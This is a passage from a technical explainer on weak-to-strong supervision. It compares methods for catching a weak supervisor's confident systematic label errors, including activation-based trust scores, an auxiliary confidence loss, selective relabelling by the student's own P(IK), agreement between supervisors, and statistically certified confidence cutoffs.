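Difficulty accounts for most of the gain for the smallest student, about a third for the next and none for the two largest. In a second control, the researchers kept the trust function's puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions. This changed fewer than 5% of the labels and slightly lowered accuracy, to 43.6% for the largest student. Many of the moves counted as wrong were good, and a chess engine often rated them above the official solution. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered more for the largest student than the last few points of label accuracy.

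These comparisons fix the number of labels in advance. In practice someone has to choose a cutoff, and the paper proposes a rule for choosing it based on a small labelled sample.

### Where a learned score fails

A trust function that trained on chess and then scored answers to knowledge questions reached only 0.556, barely above chance. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that simpler classifiers that read a model's activations also worked mainly on the kind of task they had trained on. The method therefore needs labels from a task that resembles the target, though easier questions in the same format may be enough.

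Errors that the supervisor repeats every time, called self-consistent errors, are also hard to detect from its activations. Tan and colleagues tested four types of error detectors, including classifiers that read internal activations, and all four did much worse on self-consistent errors than on errors that varied between samples. They propose a detector that also uses a second model, a verifier, which processes each answer once. Models share relatively few self-consistent errors, so the verifier can supply evidence that the first model's activations lack.

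### The student's own confidence

A pretrained student may already know that a white dog is a dog. Burns and colleagues make use of this with the auxiliary confidence loss, which adds a second term to the usual training objective:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding cutoff adjusts so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which prevents the student from drifting towards one answer.

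The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cat" for an image of a white dog. The table shows the probability of "cat" that the student learns from, depending on whether the student already favors "cat" or "dog".

| α | Student leans towards "dog" | Student leans towards "cat" |
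|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

Once α reaches 0.5, the target never favours the answer that the student leans against, however confident the supervisor was. The loss can therefore override a confident systematic error that any filter on the supervisor's confidence would keep. But it also reinforces the student's mistakes, including any shortcut it has picked up from the supervisor by that point. With a maximum α of 0.75, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training.

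On the language tasks, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also reduced late overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR with the loss, compared with about 15 in ordinary training.

The gains depended on a large gap between student and supervisor. The loss slightly hurt smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or lowered accuracy. It recovered very little when the prompt stated the weak label. The balancing step assumes the researcher knows roughly how common each answer is, and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

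Goel and colleagues measured what students trained with the confidence loss failed to learn from their supervisors. On average, the strong models scored 75.1% before training, their supervisors 79.2%, and the weakly supervised students 82.5%. Training on correct labels gave 86.3%. On the test questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right only 42.2% of the time. A student that learned everything its supervisor had learned and everything it could learn from correct labels would have reached 89.2%. Because all of these students trained with the confidence loss, the experiment doesn't show how many correct weak labels the loss itself overrode.

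### Using weak labels only where the student doesn't know the answer

Lang, Huang and Li (2026) make the choice between student and supervisor explicit in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They train the student to estimate P(IK) ("I know"), the probability that it knows the answer to a question.

1. The student answers questions from a dataset with correct labels, in this case the science questions of ARC. Each question gets the label "know" or "don't know", depending on whether the student was right.
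2. The student learns to predict that label from the question.
3. On the target task, questions with a P(IK) above 0.8 get the student's own answer as their training label. All other questions keep the weak label.
4. Each remaining weak label shifts slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

The student was Qwen-14B. The table gives its accuracy on three yes-or-no tasks with two different supervisors.

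| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
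| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method had the highest accuracy in every row, although its lead over the confidence loss was often about a point. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the selective method uses the correct ARC labels and the other methods don't. Lang, Huang and Li also trained a student on the ARC labels and the weak labels together, without using P(IK) to choose between answers. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, this student achieved about three quarters of the selective method's gain over ordinary training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Choosing between answers added the remaining 0.6 to 1.6 points.

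The method can correct a confident systematic error because its choice doesn't depend on the supervisor's confidence. It also replaces wrong labels, whereas a filter only discards them. In the earlier example of 1,100 white dogs with 1,000 wrong labels, a filter that kept all the correct labels would have to remove more than 900 wrong ones before most of the remaining labels were right. Replacing just over 450 wrong labels with correct ones would also make most of the labels right.

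The supervisor's mistakes stay in the training data where the student doesn't know the answer. Step 4 does little to correct the confident mistakes, because it weights the original label at 0.9 and the labels of similar questions at 0.1. If the supervisor gave "cat" a probability of 0.95 and every similar question had the label "dog", the new label would still be about 0.86 for "cat". The smoothing can reverse a label only if the supervisor gave it a probability below about 0.56.

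The student can also be wrong about what it knows. The ability to predict what it knows transferred unevenly from ARC to other tasks, as the table shows (0.5 is chance).

| Task | P(IK) trained on the same task | P(IK) trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.734 | 0.636 |
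| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.693 | 0.477 |

On GSM8K, the classifier trained on ARC did slightly worse than chance, so using it to decide which weak labels to replace with the student's answers would be close to choosing at random. Like the trust function, P(IK) is least reliable on tasks that differ most from its labelled data.

Every method based on the student's confidence, including the retraining method for misleading cues, fails on misconceptions that the student shares with its supervisor.

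### Agreement between supervisors

An agreement filter uses two or more supervisors and keeps only the labels they agree on. It can catch a confident systematic error if only one supervisor makes it. Suppose a second shelter volunteer, who has met dogs of every colour, labels the same 1,100 white dogs and gets them all right. The two volunteers agree only on the 100 that the first one labelled correctly, and the filter drops the other 1,000. If both volunteers had met only black dogs, they would agree on the wrong labels, which the filter would keep.

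Researchers measure how far two models share mistakes with error consistency. It compares how often the models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Two supervisors that are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. The value of k is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they make exactly the same mistakes. The table shows how an agreement filter would affect these supervisors' labels.

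| k | Labels kept | Wrong labels among them | Share of each supervisor's mistakes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 21% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 25% | 65% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 100% |

Keeping only the labels on which the supervisors agree cuts a 30% error rate in half if their mistakes are independent, but only to 25% if the correlation between their errors (k) is 0.5. High agreement can therefore be a bad sign, because the filter keeps the most labels when the supervisors share the most errors.

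Goel and colleagues extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it. An agreement filter may therefore become less useful as supervisors improve.

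Choosing supervisors from different developers helps a little. On the larger of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, two models chose the same wrong answer about 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 7.6 points more often if they shared an architecture. These effects are small next to the overall rate of 42%. At the extreme, two of Meta's Llama models, one a version of the other that could also process images, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time on the smaller leaderboard.

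Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem either, as the majority vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* showed. The paper attributes many of the shared mistakes to an attractive but wrong option, and concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or access to the relevant sources.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested an agreement filter with two supervisors on the knowledge questions. It beat randomly chosen weak labels by up to two points for five of the eight students, but was about one point worse for the three largest Qwen students. The Qwen3-8B student reached 82.9% accuracy with the filter and 83.8% with random labels. The loss could come from mistakes that the two supervisors shared or from the filter favouring easy questions, and the students' accuracies don't show which.

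A second model could also grade the supervisor's answers instead of answering independently, but it may give higher marks to models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were right. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

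### The signals compared

The table covers confident errors only.

| Signal | Confident errors it can catch | Confident errors it misses | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score from the supervisor's activations | Those that leave a trace in the activations and resemble errors in the labelled source data | Those that look the same internally as right answers, and most errors on an unfamiliar type of task | About 1,000 or more from a similar task |
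| Student's confidence, through the auxiliary loss | Those that contradict what the student already believes | Those that the student shares or learns early in training | None |
| Student's estimate of whether it knows the answer | Those on questions that the student can answer | Those on questions where the student doesn't know the answer or wrongly thinks it does | A labelled set from a similar task |
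| Agreement between supervisors | Those that only one supervisor makes | Those that the supervisors share | None beyond those used to train the supervisors |

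## Finding confident errors with a small set of correct labels

If a weak supervisor confidently labels every white animal "cat", its labels and confidence scores are the same whether those animals are cats or dogs. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the weak labels, and the most direct source is a sample of correctly labelled examples.

### Why the weak labels cannot settle it

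Li and Cai, who derived the formula for predicting which errors a linear student copies, also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can replace correct labels. Their proof uses two imaginary worlds in which each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor labels every input 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The correct answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

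| Average squared error | Correct answer is ½u + v | Correct answer is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |

The inputs, weak labels and student's predictions are identical in both worlds, but the student does worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. Any deterministic method that uses only this information must give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. A method that guesses at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Confidence scores are also the same in both worlds because they depend only on the input and the supervisor.

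One correct label is enough here because the two possible answers always have opposite signs. In general, the number of correct labels needed to tell whether the student gains is proportional to the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels.

The example assumes squared error and a linear student, but the underlying reason is more general. A trained supervisor gives the same answers whatever the truth is. A pretrained student has outside knowledge, which is how the confidence loss can correct some mistakes, but the weak labels can't be used to check whether that knowledge is right.

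### What comparing supervisors leaves out

Li and Cai's example has a second supervisor, which labels each input −2u + z − v. The two supervisors differ by 4u + 2v in both worlds, so comparing them doesn't help either. Comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they all make, because it cancels out.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used correct labels to measure how much supervisors have in common. They had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses, and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

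equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three more accurate judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

A single correlation figure can still mislead. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on examples where judges biased towards an answer's position had backed the other response. As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of decisions supported by at least three quarters of the judges fell from 90% to 79%. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 with no reversals to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent as their decisions got worse. Their two filters for shared errors need about 100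 correct labels, and neither beat a plain majority vote on eight sets of factual claims.

### Certifying a cutoff

A sample of correct labels can put an upper limit on the share of wrong labels that pass a filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a rule that works with any confidence score.

1. Draw a random sample of the data that the supervisor has labelled, and obtain correct labels for it.
2. For each possible cutoff, count the sampled examples that pass (n) and the share of them that the supervisor got wrong.
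3. Add a margin for the luck of the draw.
4. Use the lowest cutoff at which the total is within the target error rate.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound, such as 0.05 for 95% assurance. If 500 labelled examples pass the cutoff and 20 of them (4%) are wrong, the margin is about 5.5 points and the bound is about 9.5%, so the filter meets a 10% target.

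The count n includes only labelled examples that pass the filter. If the filter keeps 16% of the data, getting 500 labelled examples above the cutoff takes about 3,100 random labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the rule with 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, an error target of 10% and 90% assurance. It chose a cutoff of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of a separate pool of puzzles, and the error rate among those stayed below 10%. About 474 of the labelled puzzles passed, which made the margin about 4.9 points, so at most about 5% of those puzzles can have had wrong labels.

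### The price of trying many cutoffs

The 90% assurance applies to a cutoff chosen in advance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried 3,000 cutoffs and kept one that looked good, and each extra cutoff makes a lucky result more likely. The usual correction divides δ by the number of cutoffs. With 474 puzzles, this raises the margin to 10.4 points, which alone exceeds the target. The lowest corrected bound at any cutoff was 15.1%, so none met the target. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that their reported cutoff has a weaker guarantee.

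The paper suggests trying fewer cutoffs, such as 100. By the same formula, the best bound in this run would still have been above 12%. The paper also suggests choosing the cutoff on one part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest, which removes the need for a correction. With an even split, only about 237 puzzles in the testing half would pass the cutoff. The margin would then be 7 points, so the observed error rate could be no higher than 3%.

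A more precise margin would help. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which filters AI-written answers to math problems, uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, calculated from the binomial distribution. The table compares the two bounds at 95% assurance.

| Labelled examples that pass | Wrong | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
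| 150 | 0 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 29 | 0 | 22.7% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 0 | 27.4% | 13.9% |

Neither bound holds if the labelled sample comes from a different source than the data to be filtered. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) considers cases such as setting a cutoff on recordings of some kinds of machine and applying it to others. It partly addresses the problem by computing a cutoff for each kind of machine in the labelled data and using the strictest, but this guarantees nothing about kinds of machine missing from the sample.

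### Errors confined to a small group

The last row of the table shows why a small group is hard to certify. With 20 labelled white dogs above the cutoff, the Hoeffding margin alone is about 27 points. Even if all 20 labels are right, both bounds are at least 10%.

An overall bound can hide such a group, as overall calibration can, because all 20 mistakes among the 500 examples could be white dogs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* points out that an overall guarantee provides no way to detect this.

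The trust function's results contain a mild case. With OLMo2-1B as the supervisor, the selected labels were 92.9% correct on average across five knowledge benchmarks, but only 75.5% correct on SocialIQA.

Exposing a bad group takes far fewer labels than certifying a good one. If the supervisor mislabels all 20 white dogs in the labelled sample, the exact method puts the group's error rate at 86% or more. Even three white dogs would almost certainly expose a supervisor that mislabels 90% of them. The difficulty is getting white dogs into the sample, since a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the data.

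Certifying each group separately can also leave no usable predictions. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines whether a limited sample can support any guarantee at the desired level of detail. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) describes groups where the score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the error rate in such a group is above the target, no cutoff will certify the group, however many labels are available.

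### Checks to run and what they cost

The most useful check is to measure accuracy above the confidence cutoff separately for each group or topic. Showing with 95% confidence that one topic's error rate above the cutoff is below 10% takes at least 29 correctly labelled examples that pass the cutoff, with the weak supervisor right on all of them. For 20 topics, correcting for multiple tests raises this to 57 examples per topic, or 1,140 in total.

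Xu and colleagues show that an average score can hide a systematic error. Students trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's chest X-ray labels averaged about 0.62 across 15 labels but scored 0.284, far worse than chance, on "No Finding", which applies to more than half of the X-rays. The weak label for all 15 was BiomedCLIP's score for "abnormal", even though "No Finding" means the patient is healthy. A few dozen correct labels would expose that mistake. But hernias appear in only 0.2% of the X-rays, so finding 29 of them would require randomly sampling about 14,500 X-rays.

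Someone who can't name the groups in advance has to search for them. Labelling the lowest-confidence examples is a common way to use a small labelling budget, but it can miss high-confidence mistakes (*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, 2018). Lakkaraju and colleagues partition the data by the similarity of the inputs and the classifier's confidence. They then use some labels to explore new partitions and others to check partitions where they have already found confident errors.

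Any sample that favours certain examples needs a record of each example's chance of selection. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), known selection probabilities make it possible to combine human and model labels without bias, even if the model's errors are systematic. An example with a one-in-ten chance of selection is then weighted as ten examples.

Another check is to compare the share of errors that are of one type before and after filtering. In the earlier example of 10,000 labels, a random sample of 400 would contain about 40 confident systematic errors and 80 diffuse ones, of which about 36 and 8 would pass the filter. These counts are large enough to show the shift towards systematic errors. One sample is enough for both counts if the filter keeps about half of the data, but a filter that keeps 5% would leave only about 20 of the 400, so the retained set would need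 its own sample. Someone also has to sort the errors by type, which takes longer than marking labels right or wrong.

The last check measures how often the trained student repeats the supervisor's known mistakes. It needs labelled examples that the student didn't train on, and it is most informative when researchers also test the student before training it on weak labels, because a mistake the student already made isn't one it copied. The check requires a training run for every version of the filter, and confident mistakes are scarce. If 4% of 500 confident labels are wrong, there are 20 mistakes to test, and a student that repeats 10 of them could have a true repeat rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

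### Training on the correct labels instead

Correct labels can also train the student directly. On the tissue images, Xu and colleagues' student scored 0.868 with 100 expert labels alone and 0.851 after they added 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP. With 5,000 expert labels, adding the BiomedCLIP labels lowered the score by almost 0.1.

Confidence filtering reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The filter kept about 51% of the weak labels, including about 59% of the correct ones and 31% of the wrong ones, which raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Filtering slightly lowered the student's score, by 0.005 to 0.007, with 20 or fewer expert labels, and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 with 50 or more.

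Xu and colleagues propose adding weak labels only if a student trained on correct labels alone scores below the level that the weak labels can reach. This test needs only 10 to 50 correct labels for validation. It predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 cases, but with 10 or 20 validation labels, the result sometimes changed with the random seed. The students were also much smaller than the supervisor, so weak labels might stop helping at a different point for a strong student.

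### When no one can supply correct labels

Disagreements between supervisors set a minimum on the error rate. If two supervisors disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning in a method that finds every set of results consistent with the judges' answers, including those in which the judges share errors. If the supervisors agree on everything, their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

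An outside assumption can narrow the range. In Li and Cai's example, if the part of the truth the student can't express has a size of at most ρ, the student's gain must lie between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ. With ρ = 1, the range runs from −1 to 3, which covers both worlds. With ρ below 0.5, the gain must be positive. But ρ can't be confirmed from the weak labels, so this conclusion depends on the assumption being correct.

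People may also be able to check the supervisor on easier questions whose answers they can verify. This would catch a supervisor that fails on both easy and hard questions, but not the imagined chess supervisor that always looks for a capture.
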